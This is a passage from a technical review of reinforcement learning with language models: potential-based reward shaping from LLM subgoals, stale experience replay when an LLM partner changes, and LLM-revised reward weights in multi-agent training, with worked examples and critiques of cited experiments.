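Accurate scores make the problem worse. A subgoal that the learner has just completed should score close to 1, and a new one that it has barely started should score close to 0. Each completed subgoal therefore adds about $\gamma^t c$ to the learner's discounted return, and no later term cancels it. In effect, the learner gets a bonus of about $c$ for every completed subgoal, including useless ones.

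Suppose a robot already carries the parcel it has to deliver. It can go to the hallway and then to the recipient, where it receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. It can also visit the mailroom first, which takes one extra step. The LLM's plan is "go to the mailroom" followed by "deliver the parcel". The mailroom subgoal scores 1 in the mailroom and 0 elsewhere, and the delivery subgoal scores 0 until the robot has delivered the parcel. The discount factor is 0.9 and the terminal potential is zero.

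On the direct route, the shaping rewards are all zero and the return is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. On the detour, delivery comes one step later and contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, but the robot also receives $0.9c - 0 = 0.9c$ for reaching the mailroom. The subgoal then changes, and leaving the mailroom brings no penalty because the mailroom's score for the new subgoal is 0.

| Route | Return from the task | Return with the old subgoal in both terms | Return with the new subgoal in the first term |
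|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Through the mailroom | 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.9c | 0.81 |

The detour returns more than the direct route once $c$ exceeds 0.1. If engineers use the scores unscaled ($c = 1$), the detour returns 1.71, almost twice as much. Every score in this example is reasonable, and the LLM's only mistake is to include a pointless errand in its plan.

A planner that kept sending the robot back and forth between the mailroom and the hallway would do more damage. The robot would collect $0.9c$ at every step, for a discounted total of $9c$ over an endless run. Delivering the parcel from the hallway is worth 1, so once $c$ exceeds about 0.11, the best policy in the shaped problem is never to deliver it, the same failure as in the bicycle example.

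### Using the new subgoal in the first term

The repair is to let the first term use the subgoal that is current on arrival:

$$F(s,g,s',g') = \gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$$

This is ordinary potential-based shaping with the pair $(s,g)$ as the state. The rewards for arriving at and leaving $(s_t,g_t)$ now contain the same potential, so the sum telescopes again. In the example, the delivery subgoal scores 0 in the mailroom, so the robot gains nothing by going there. If the LLM scored it 0.5, the robot would receive $0.45c$ on arrival and lose $0.5c$ one step later, which discounts to $0.45c$ and cancels the gain.

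Bahrpeyma likewise treats potentials that follow the steps of a plan as fixed functions of an enlarged state. A potential can also depend on every state visited so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes if the first term of each reward uses the history that includes the new state.

*STO-RL* (2026) also has an LLM order subgoals, but its potential depends on both progress through that order and the time since the episode began. This avoids the mismatch between old and new subgoals. However, the formula gives a negative potential at the end of an episode, so the program has to override it there for the guarantee to hold.

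*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct pairing and sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. It takes subgoals from tasks written in a formal language and scores progress with simple measures such as the distance to an object. In the hardest test, where a robot arm picks up and places cubes, shaping raised success rates from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. It helped little or not at all in two simpler environments, so a correct potential doesn't always speed up learning.

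### What the planner's rule must depend on

With the corrected formula, the sum telescopes along any sequence of subgoals, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies no matter how the planner works. The convergence guarantees do depend on the planner, because they require the pairs $(s,g)$ to form an MDP. For that, the planner must follow a fixed rule, and apart from random sampling, the next subgoal may depend only on $s$, $g$ and $s'$.

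The definition of the goal-augmented MDP includes this condition, but the algorithm violates it because the next subgoal can depend on a clock, a step counter and a stored plan, all hidden from the learner. The LLM replans at fixed intervals and after too many steps without success. When the learner completes a subgoal, the next one comes from the stored plan. If a plan contains "go to the hallway" twice, once before "get the key" and once before "open the door", the learner can be in the same pair $(s,g)$ both times and still receive different subgoals next.

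How much this matters depends on what the state leaves out. With the corrected formula, the Q-learning target for a table that already holds the values $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,g)$ is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s',g')\big] = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s,g).$$

The next subgoal cancels out, so if $s$ contains everything relevant to the future, the same table is correct for every planner, just as the same $Q^*$ was correct for every source of hints. Tabular Q-learning converges to this table even if the planner breaks the rule, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every pair. If both terms use the old subgoal, nothing cancels, and the correct values depend on how the planner chooses subgoals.

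The cancellation doesn't help a learner with a limited view. In MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that Hounwanou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used for experiments, the learner sees only a 7-by-7 window of squares. If the planner knows more than that, its subgoals can carry hidden information, as the hints about the guard did, and the condition on the planner's rule matters again.

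Engineers can meet the condition by adding the clock, the counter and the plan to the learner's state, but there are far too many possible plans to list in a table. It is simpler to have the LLM write one plan for each task before training and show the learner its position in that plan. A fixed plan also stops the LLM from wording the same subgoal differently each time, which would produce pairs that the learner has never visited. The program can also store the LLM's score for each pair and reuse it, which keeps $\Phi$ fixed and saves calls to the LLM. The theorem for a fixed potential doesn't cover scores that the LLM revises during training.

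### A check with three states

Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim numerically on an MDP with three states. Moving forward twice takes the learner from the first state to the last and gives a reward of 1 on the second move, while staying gives a reward of -0.1 and sends the learner back to the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving forward twice is the best policy, with a return of 0.9. They compared all four deterministic policies under four potentials, one of them with values up to 20 times the size of the task's reward, and the same policy was best under each.

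This check can't detect the problem described above because the MDP has no subgoals. The potential therefore depends only on the state, which makes the printed formula the same as the ordinary one from 1999.

The numbers also show that the potential of the last state wasn't always zero. With a potential of 1 in every state, the reported return is 0.71, which equals $0.9 - 1 + 0.81$. The 0.81 is $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which would be zero if the terminal potential were zero. The proof assumes that this term vanishes over an infinite run, but this task ends after two steps.

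In the same MDP, a potential of −3 in the last state and 0 in the other two changes the best policy. Moving forward then returns $0.9 - 0.81 \times 3 = -1.53$, while staying forever returns −1. That potential is much smaller than the largest one in the check. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a negative potential, but if the task can end in several ways, a positive terminal potential can also mislead the learner by making the wrong ending look attractive.

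The parcel example would be a better test. It has only a few places and two subgoals, so a program could quickly compare every deterministic policy under both formulas.

### How good the plans were

Before training any learner, Hounwanou and colleagues tested the planner on its own. They gave 20 MiniGrid tasks to Qwen-2.5, an open-weight LLM with 14 billion parameters, and compared its plans with reference plans they had written by hand. On average, the LLM's plans covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals and contained 5.3 extraneous ones. They averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the reference plans. Many of the LLM's subgoals described small movements, such as turning to face a wall.

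The test counted a subgoal as covered if the LLM's version contained at least half of its main words, so it may have missed good paraphrases. Some of the "extraneous" subgoals may also be necessary steps described in more detail. Still, when both terms use the old subgoal, the learner can earn a bonus of up to about $c$ for each subgoal it completes, so a plan with several pointless subgoals can reward the learner for several detours.

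### The MiniGrid pilot

The only training experiment used DoorKey-6×6, a small version of the key-and-door task. Hounwanou and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with PPO that also received the LLM's subgoals. Each system had three runs of 30,000 steps.

| | PPO alone | PPO with the LLM planner |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the last quarter of episodes | 28.1% | 9.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.8–65.2% | 0–14.3% |
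| LLM calls per run | 0 | about 30 |
| Subgoals completed, according to the check | – | 0 |

The researchers set $c$ to zero because scoring progress would have taken about two LLM calls per step, which meant weeks of computing on the available hardware. The experiment therefore didn't test shaping.

It didn't really test subgoals either. The completion check searched for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the LLM wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", which never matched. The learner therefore stayed on the first subgoal of its plan throughout every episode, and its extra input carried no information about its progress. Even with shaping switched on, the residual from changing subgoals would hardly have appeared.

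Three runs are also too few to show that the planner made learning worse. If both systems were equally good, all three PPO runs would beat all three planner runs one time in 20 by chance. The confidence intervals also overlap. Hounwanou and colleagues attribute PPO's higher average to a single run. They note that PPO typically needs about 500,000 steps to master this task, nearly 17 times as many as it had in the pilot.

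A pilot of this size can still find faults in the software and give a rough idea of the cost. This one showed that the program runs without crashing, and that a mismatch in wording can disable the planner without causing an error. An engineer who logged only the success rate might have blamed the LLM's plans or the learning algorithm. Hounwanou and colleagues suggest letting an LLM judge completion instead, which would handle varied wording but add one LLM call per step.

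Better evidence that an LLM can help with this kind of task comes from rewards without any guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained PPO on the larger DoorKey-8×8 for 3,000 episodes in each of ten runs. The average success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% with reward functions that an LLM wrote and, where necessary, revised after short trial runs. In FourRooms, where the learner only has to reach a goal, the same method lowered the average from 27.2% to 23.3%.

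## Experience replay when teammates are still learning

Experience replay is harmless in a fixed environment. But if an LLM takes part in the task and its policy changes, the replay buffer still contains the results of the LLM's earlier behaviour. The learner keeps training on those results, even if engineers restart its step sizes or erase its estimates. Much of the research on this problem is about teams of learners, where every teammate's policy keeps changing.

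### Fitting a partner that never existed

Suppose the buffer holds $N$ transitions in which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu_i$ be the partner's policy when the learner collected the $i$th of them. The next state in that transition is a draw from the kernel $P_{\mu_i}$, so sampling uniformly from the buffer gives the average of these kernels:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{\mu_i}(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \bar\mu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b), \qquad \bar\mu(b|s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(b|s).$$

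This is the kernel the learner would face if its partner followed the averaged policy $\bar\mu$. The learner fits its estimates to a partner that follows $\bar\mu$, even if its real partner has never followed that policy.

For example, suppose a learner and an LLM each choose left or right, and the learner earns 1 if the choices match. The LLM chooses left 90% of the time until an update, and 10% of the time afterwards. The buffer holds the latest 10,000 transitions. When 2,000 of them are new, the learner estimates from the buffer that the LLM chooses left with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which is true of neither version. The learner therefore keeps choosing left, although left now earns only 0.1 on average. Its estimates for left and right become equal after about 5,000 new transitions. By then it has earned about 4,000 less than it would have by switching immediately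 after the update.

This calculation assumes the learner explores equally often before and after the update. If it chose at random before and picks left 95% of the time afterwards, it needs nearly 7,000 new transitions, because few of them show what picking right earns now.

The mixture can also favour an action that is best against neither version of the teammate. Suppose the learner can also wait, for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. With equal exploration, it prefers to wait when the buffer holds between 3,750 and 6,250 new transitions, even though left was better than waiting before the update and right is better after it.

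*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) describes independent Q-learning, the simplest approach to training a team, in which each learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. The review names non-stationarity as the biggest challenge for this approach. Before 2017, researchers who combined independent Q-learning with neural networks often used short replay buffers or no replay.

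### Weighting old transitions

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two remedies that let learners keep a long buffer. One is importance weighting, which makes old data count as if the current partner had produced them. Let $f(b)$ be the training loss when the partner takes action $b$. The learner needs the average of $f$ under the partner's current policy, but the data come from an old one. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability gives

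$$\sum_b \mu_{\text{now}}(b|s)\,f(b) = \sum_b \mu_{\text{old}}(b|s)\,\frac{\mu_{\text{now}}(b|s)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(b|s)}\,f(b).$$

The program therefore stores the probability of the partner's action with each transition. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the loss by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one. This works only if the partner's old policy gave a nonzero probability to every action that its current policy might take.

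In the example, an old transition in which the LLM chose left gets a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and one in which it chose right gets $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Among 8,000 old transitions, the 7,200 lefts have a total weight of 800, and the 800 rights have a total weight of 7,200. The weighted data therefore give the correct 10% probability of left, and the learner can switch to right almost immediately.

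The weights also add noise, because a few transitions have most of the total weight. The 8,000 old transitions are worth about 986 new ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. With several teammates, the weight is the product of their ratios. If four teammates changed in this way, the largest weight would be $9^4 = 6{,}561$, and the 8,000 old transitions would be worth about two new ones.

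### Tagging transitions with the stage of training

The other remedy is to give the learner an extra input that shows when in training a transition occurred, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint. In principle, the learner could take its teammates' complete policies as input, but a neural network has far too many weights for that. The buffer covers only the sequence of policies that the teammates actually had, so a few numbers that identify a point in that sequence should be enough. Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration and the exploration rate, which is the probability that a teammate picks a random action.

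With a fingerprint $e$, the learner estimates the solution of a separate Bellman equation for each stage:

$$Q(s,a,e) = r_e(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\mu_e}(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a',e).$$

Here $r_e$ and $\mu_e$ are the average reward and the teammates' policy at stage $e$. Old and new transitions no longer contradict each other, because the learner in the example can store a value of 0.9 for choosing left before the update and 0.1 after it. If the learner stores these values in a table, the old data contribute nothing to the current estimates, but a neural network can still use them to learn what the stages have in common.

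### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in the strategy game StarCraft. Each learner controlled one soldier and saw only the area around it. Teams of three or five learners fought teams of the same size run by the game's built-in program. Learners shared a reward for damaging their opponents and a final bonus for their team's remaining health. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

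The experiments used feedforward networks, which take only the current observation as input, and recurrent networks, which also keep a memory of the episode so far. To reduce noise, Foerster and colleagues limited the importance weights to between 0.01 and 2. For a team of $n$ agents, they also took the $(n-1)$th root of each weight, then divided the weights by their running average.

| Network | Team size | Gain from importance weights over plain replay | Gain from fingerprints over plain replay |
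|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 3 | Small | Large |
| Feedforward | 5 | Small | Large |
| Recurrent | 3 | None | None |
| Recurrent | 5 | None | Clear, but smaller |

In these tasks, replay with neither remedy beat training without replay in every case, even though the replayed data was stale. Without the variety of data that a buffer provides, the learners fitted their estimates too closely to their current behaviour once exploration became rare.

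The importance weights worked reasonably well early on, but became noisy as exploration declined. Suppose a teammate at first chose uniformly among ten actions, and now picks one of them 98% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Nine in ten early transitions get a weight of 0.02, and the rest get 9.8, which the upper limit cuts to 2.

Taking roots of the weights weakens the correction further. If two teammates both go from choosing left 90% of the time to choosing it 10% of the time, the square roots of the correct weights reweight the old data as if each chose left half of the time. The weights were also only approximate in StarCraft, because each soldier acts on observations that its teammates don't share.

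Fingerprints didn't help the recurrent networks in teams of three, apparently because those networks could already infer the stage of training, since an episode full of random moves must come from early on. Foerster and colleagues found that a linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly accurately from a recurrent network's memory, even without fingerprints. Combining fingerprints with importance weights brought no further gain. The iteration number in the fingerprint also keeps rising after the teammates' policies have settled, so the network has to learn that many different fingerprints describe the same policies.

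The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still suggests fingerprints for multi-agent replay and adds the policy version as a possible tag.

### How long the buffer should be

A shorter buffer discards data from an old partner sooner but leaves fewer samples for each estimate. The first three columns below are for the left-or-right game, and the last is for a larger task with 200 state-action pairs.

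| Buffer size | New transitions before the learner switches | Reward lost | Average transitions per pair in the larger task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.5 |

If the partner changes gradually, the best length depends on its speed. Suppose the LLM's probability of choosing left moves by $\rho$ per transition. An average over the last $N$ transitions then lags by about $\rho N/2$ and has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. Adding the squares of these errors and minimising the sum gives

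$$N = (2\rho^2)^{-1/3}.$$

A short window makes the estimate noisy, and a long one biases it towards older policies. If the probability falls from 90% to 10% over 10,000 transitions, the best window length is about 430 transitions. If the same fall takes a million transitions, the best length is about 9,200. *Policy as Data* (2026) derives a bound with the same trade-off for a single learner whose own policy changes.

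A program can also keep old transitions but sample them less often. Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, tried this with a team of predators learning to catch a prey whose policy stayed fixed. The sampling probability fell by 0.001% with each step back in time, so a transition about 69,000 steps old was half as likely to be sampled as the newest one. The predators earned more reward than with uniform sampling, but the comparison used only one run of each method.

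*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) presents PQN, an algorithm that works without a large replay buffer. PQN gets varied data by running many copies of the environment in parallel, and trains on what they have just produced. A team version beat QMIX, a standard method that uses replay, in a fast version of the StarCraft tasks. It also beat a related replay-based method in the cooking game Overcooked. PQN also stabilises its networks differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of stale data. Parallel copies need little extra compute in a simulator, but with an LLM as partner, each copy needs its own calls to the model.

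Long buffers don't always hurt performance. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents through self-play in three small games, and performance didn't fall when the value network used a buffer up to 64 times the size of the latest batch.

One possible reason is that a change in the partner may affect only some transitions. When the LLM on the delivery robot's intercom changes, old attempts at the door become misleading, but sorting parcels still earns 2. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea. After detecting a change, its method favours old transitions whose estimated values have changed least.

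They tested it on simulated robots by altering friction and joint damping halfway through training. After the largest change in one task, their method scored 9,856 on average, compared with 8,044 for the best of four alternatives. Prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large prediction errors, did worst at 5,204. Once a learner has adapted, outdated transitions often have the largest errors, so prioritised replay can end up favouring them. When nothing changed, all five methods performed about equally. The experiments did not test changes in a partner's policy.

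Emptying the buffer after a change requires a reliable way to detect the change. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents to communicate and changed the reward after 20,000 episodes. Their detector raised about 11 false alarms before the change and took an average of 251 episodes to detect it. A simpler detector took 104 episodes but raised about 298 false alarms before the change. Each result comes from three runs. If every alarm emptied the buffer, even their detector would discard good data about 11 times before the reward changed.

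### Weights and labels for an LLM partner

Importance weights require the LLM's action probabilities both when the learner collects a transition and when it replays that transition. The program can store the earlier probability, but it has to query the current LLM for the later one. A batch of 32 transitions can therefore require 32 calls per update, unless states recur often enough to reuse the results.

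A hosted model may not report these probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities). In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got log probabilities from these models with reasoning switched off, but not when requiring answers in a fixed format, which is how an engineer would usually ask an LLM for an action.

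Token probabilities also differ from action probabilities, unless the LLM can answer only "left" or "right" and each is a single token. Otherwise, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that lead to it, including every possible chain of reasoning. Engineers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, but this requires many more calls. Weighting may fail completely if the LLM always gives the same answer to a prompt, because a version that always chose left leaves no data about what happens when its successor chooses right.

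Engineers who run the LLM themselves have more options. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for training LLMs on their own past outputs, computes and stores the token probabilities when a record enters the buffer. It also limits the buffer's size, which limits how old the records can get. For example, if the buffer had room for 10,000 records and received 500 new ones per round, no record would be more than 20 rounds old.

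The stored probabilities can still be wrong. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo et al., 2026) points out that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give the same token different probabilities, even with the same weights. An error of 1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the ratio for a 20-token reply by 22%. If the new LLM divides text into tokens differently, the program also has to convert old replies before comparing them. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for teams of different LLMs and reduces the influence of replies from models that differ greatly from the one in training.

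Fingerprints work without probabilities, but they require a label that changes when the LLM does. OpenAI gives some models dated names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which a program can store with each transition. However, the LLM served under a dated name can change while the name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected three changes in six months on an endpoint for deepseek-chat-v3-0324. The learner would then mix data from different versions under one label.

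Even an accurate label may not help at first, because the name of a new LLM version doesn't indicate how that version behaves. In StarCraft, by contrast, the exploration rate changed gradually, so the network could carry its estimates over from one stage to the next. A better fingerprint might come from the LLM's answers to a fixed set of test prompts. In the left-or-right game, the fingerprint could be the share of answers that are "left", which would fall from about 0.9 to 0.1 whether or not the provider announced the update. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) uses a similar technique to give one of a learner's networks information about how another has changed, but doesn't apply it to an LLM.

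### Recording the partner's action

The program can often observe the LLM's action $b$, even if it can't observe the action probabilities. It can then store $b$ with each transition and learn $P(s'|s,a,b)$ instead of the induced kernel. $P(s'|s,a,b)$ doesn't depend on the LLM's policy, so old transitions remain valid. Only the estimate of $\mu(b|s)$ has to come from recent data.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) argue for this approach in two-player games, on the grounds that a learner that doesn't record its opponent's actions can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's changing policy. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the payoff whenever someone plays paper. A model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while a model given only one player's actions became less accurate than it was before training.

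*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) applies a related idea to replay. It keeps the record of who met whom but generates new actions for the other players, using models fitted to their observed behaviour.

For the delivery robot, the program would record whether the LLM buzzed. It would learn from old and new data together that the door opens with probability 0.9 after a buzz and 0.1 otherwise. If an update raised the LLM's chance of buzzing from 0.25 to 0.75, the program could estimate the new rate from 100 new calls with a standard error of about four percentage points. It could then recalculate the values and have the robot try the door, without waiting for new transitions to replace the old ones. With a larger state space, the learner would need a neural network to model $P(s'|s,a,b)$, and errors in that model could lead to a poor policy even if the estimate of the LLM's behaviour were accurate.

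## Reward weights that a language model revises during training

An old transition can mislead a learner whose partner has changed its behaviour, because it records the effects of the earlier behaviour. If an LLM helps to set the reward, a transition can become outdated even when every partner behaves as before. The stored next state is still a fair sample, but the stored reward was computed with the weights in use at the time.

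Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in teams whose operator can give new instructions during training. In one game, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time without the LLM's help and 15.2% of the time when the LLM revised the reward after every episode. Smoothing the revisions raised success to 86.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to the changing reward and to outdated rewards in the replay buffer, but several of their other results don't fit this explanation.

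### From an instruction to a reward

The researchers wrote five features for each game, each of which scores one aspect of the state. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The features measure how close the agents are to landmarks, how well the team covers all of them, how well it avoids collisions, how spread out it is and how fast it moves. A small open-weight LLM, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads an instruction such as "avoid collisions" and returns a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 5 for each feature $\phi_j$. The weighted sum is the potential:

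$$\Phi(s;w) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j(s)$$

The program adds the usual shaping reward, $\gamma\Phi(s';w) - \Phi(s;w)$, to the game's reward. The LLM stays frozen. The five weights change only when the operator gives a new instruction or the LLM gives a different answer to the same instruction.

The team learns with QMIX, a form of Q-learning for agents that share a reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own actions from what it has observed. During training, another network, the mixer, combines these estimates into a value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the whole team, under the constraint

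$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's value. If each agent picks its own best action, the combined actions are also the best joint action for the team, so the agents can act separately after training.

Potential-based shaping is an odd choice for steering a team. If the fixed-potential theorem applies, an operator who asks for fewer collisions can change how fast the team learns, but not which policy is best. A new instruction also can't affect a team that has finished training, because the agents don't see it. Keddouri and colleagues gave ten different instructions to one trained team, and its success and collision rates were the same for all ten.

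### When the potential changes between steps

With a fixed potential, the amount added on reaching a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Suppose the weights can change at every step, and the program uses the current weights $w_t$ for both terms of that step's reward. Reaching $s_t$ then adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t;w_{t-1})$ to the return, while leaving it subtracts $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t;w_t)$. Over $T$ steps, the part that fails to cancel is

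$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(w_{t-1}-w_t)\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

This is the same kind of residual that a change of subgoal leaves. Suppose the LLM raises the weight for coverage from 1 to 5 while the coverage feature is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the team gained 0.5 when it reached that state but loses 2.5 when it leaves, a net penalty of 2 for covering the landmarks well when the weight changed.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to avoid the residual. Each state keeps the potential that was in force when the learner reached it:

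$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The terms for reaching and leaving a state are equal again, so the best policy stays the same however the potential changes. With several learners, the set of Nash equilibria (where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy) also stays the same, but shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

They tested the result with potentials that never converge. In a maze, a Q-learner drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. It took longer to learn than it did without shaping, but still found the shortest route, which was 41 steps. In a coordination game, two agents rarely learned the best joint policy without shaping, and random potentials made them more likely to learn it.

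These tests are less demanding than they appear because the random draws have a fixed average for each state. For a tabular learner, the draws amount to a fixed potential plus noise. A potential whose average drifts would be harder to learn with.

The proof of the 2012 result concerns the return from a sequence of states, regardless of how the learner collects its data, and the experiments use Q-learning, which is off-policy. Keddouri and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an on-policy guarantee that experience replay breaks. The experiments don't use a replay buffer, though, and Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't cover shaping rewards that a program recomputes during replay.

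The residual is zero in the QMIX experiments because the LLM revises the weights only between episodes. Within an episode, $w_{t-1} = w_t$ at every step, so every term of the sum is zero.

The paper doesn't mention setting the potential of the last state to zero. If the program doesn't do so, the return of a 25-step Simple Spread episode includes that potential multiplied by $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$, and each revision of the weights changes the task.

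### How stored rewards go stale

QMIX's replay buffer held the last 5,000 episodes, and the program stored each shaped reward as a single number. A transition from episode 1,000 therefore kept the reward computed with that episode's weights until about episode 6,000. A training batch could mix rewards from thousands of different sets of weights.

Whether this does harm depends on which transitions are old. Suppose each action always leads to the same next state, and let $\bar w(s,a)$ be the average weights over the stored transitions for that action. Because the potential is linear in the weights, the average stored shaping reward is

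$$\gamma\Phi(s';\bar w(s,a)) - \Phi(s;\bar w(s,a)).$$

If $\bar w$ is the same for every state and action, this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so the mixture is harmless. Problems start when the data for some actions are older than the data for others.

For example, suppose a robot can finish its task by route A for a reward of 1, or by route B for a reward of 0.8. The potential is zero at the end of the task, so the shaped reward is the task reward minus the potential of the starting state. A revision raises the starting state's potential from 0 to 0.5.

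| Rewards in the buffer | Average for route A | Average for route B |
|---|---|---|
| All from before the revision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Half old and half new for each route | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| New for A, old for B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All recomputed with the new potential | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If a robot has recently used only route A, the third row applies and the robot comes to prefer the worse route. Trying route B again would correct the mistake, but it could recur after the next revision.

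### Freezing and smoothing the weights

Keddouri and colleagues tested two ways to stabilise the reward. The first, a phase-based freeze, divides training into $K$ phases of equal length. The LLM sets the weights at the start of each phase, and they stay fixed until the phase ends.

The freeze doesn't empty the buffer, so outdated rewards remain for 5,000 episodes after each change. Over 100,000 episodes of training, the buffer would hold a mixture of old and new rewards 20% of the time with five phases and 95% of the time with 20 phases. The paper doesn't give $K$. Bahrpeyma suggests flushing or reweighting the buffer at each phase boundary, which removes the old rewards or gives them less weight but makes less use of past data.

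The second method is exponential smoothing. After episode $k$, the program moves the weights only part of the way towards the LLM's latest answer:

$$w_{k+1} = \alpha\,w_{\text{LLM}} + (1-\alpha)\,w_k$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a weight that the LLM raises from 1 to 5 reaches 1.8 after one episode, 3.7 after five and 4.95 after twenty. The buffer still takes 5,000 episodes to replace its contents, so after a lasting change, smoothing hardly shortens the time that outdated rewards stay in the buffer. Smoothing is better at reducing random variation. If the LLM's answers varied independently around a fixed average, the smoothed weight would have a third of their standard deviation.

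### Results in three games

Each condition had five runs of 100,000 episodes. In the condition without freezing or smoothing, the program queried the LLM after every episode. Keddouri and colleagues chose this schedule as an upper limit on how often an operator might intervene.

The other two games were Level-Based Foraging, where agents must work together to collect food, and a simplified StarCraft battle between teams of three. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent. Depending on the game, success means covering every landmark, collecting at least one item of food or winning the battle.

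| Condition | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Weights revised every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Weights frozen in phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

On Simple Spread, every run with revisions after every episode collapsed. The best of them reached 18.0%, while the worst run without shaping reached 67.0%. Freezing and smoothing both did significantly better than no shaping, but the difference between them was not significant. The paper later describes its main results as best-checkpoint figures. If they are, the teams with constant revisions never did much better than 15%, so they failed to learn the task rather than learning it and then losing the skill.

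Keddouri and colleagues propose that the effect of revisions depends on how well the team does without shaping. A team that almost never succeeds benefits from any shaping, even if the weights keep changing. A fairly competent team gains from stable shaping but suffers from constant revisions, and a nearly perfect team has little to gain.

The evidence for each of these three regimes comes from a single game, and the games also differ in episode length, how often they give rewards and the kind of cooperation they require. The researchers therefore present the idea as a hypothesis. The regime also depends on the learning method as well as the game. When they replaced QMIX with VDN, a simpler method, success on foraging without shaping rose from 0.1% to 49.6%.

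The experiments also lack a condition with fixed weights chosen by hand. Stable shaping clearly helped on Simple Spread and foraging, but the same features might have helped just as much without an LLM.

### Does drift explain the collapse?

VDN adds up the agents' values instead of passing them through a mixer, so $Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i$. The shaping, the training budget and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. On Simple Spread, success was 80.0% without shaping, 75.2% with revisions after every episode and 81.6% with smoothing. Success was thus 4.8 percentage points lower with revisions after every episode than without shaping, compared with 59.2 points lower for QMIX. VDN's drop could easily be noise, since the standard deviations were about 11. VDN also trained on outdated rewards, so they cannot explain QMIX's collapse by themselves. Either QMIX's mixer made the team more vulnerable,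 or something else went wrong in the QMIX runs.

The choice of smoothing factor raises another doubt. Keddouri and colleagues picked 0.2 after one run at each of six values on Simple Spread:

| $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate (%) | 76.0 | 75.0 | 42.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 |

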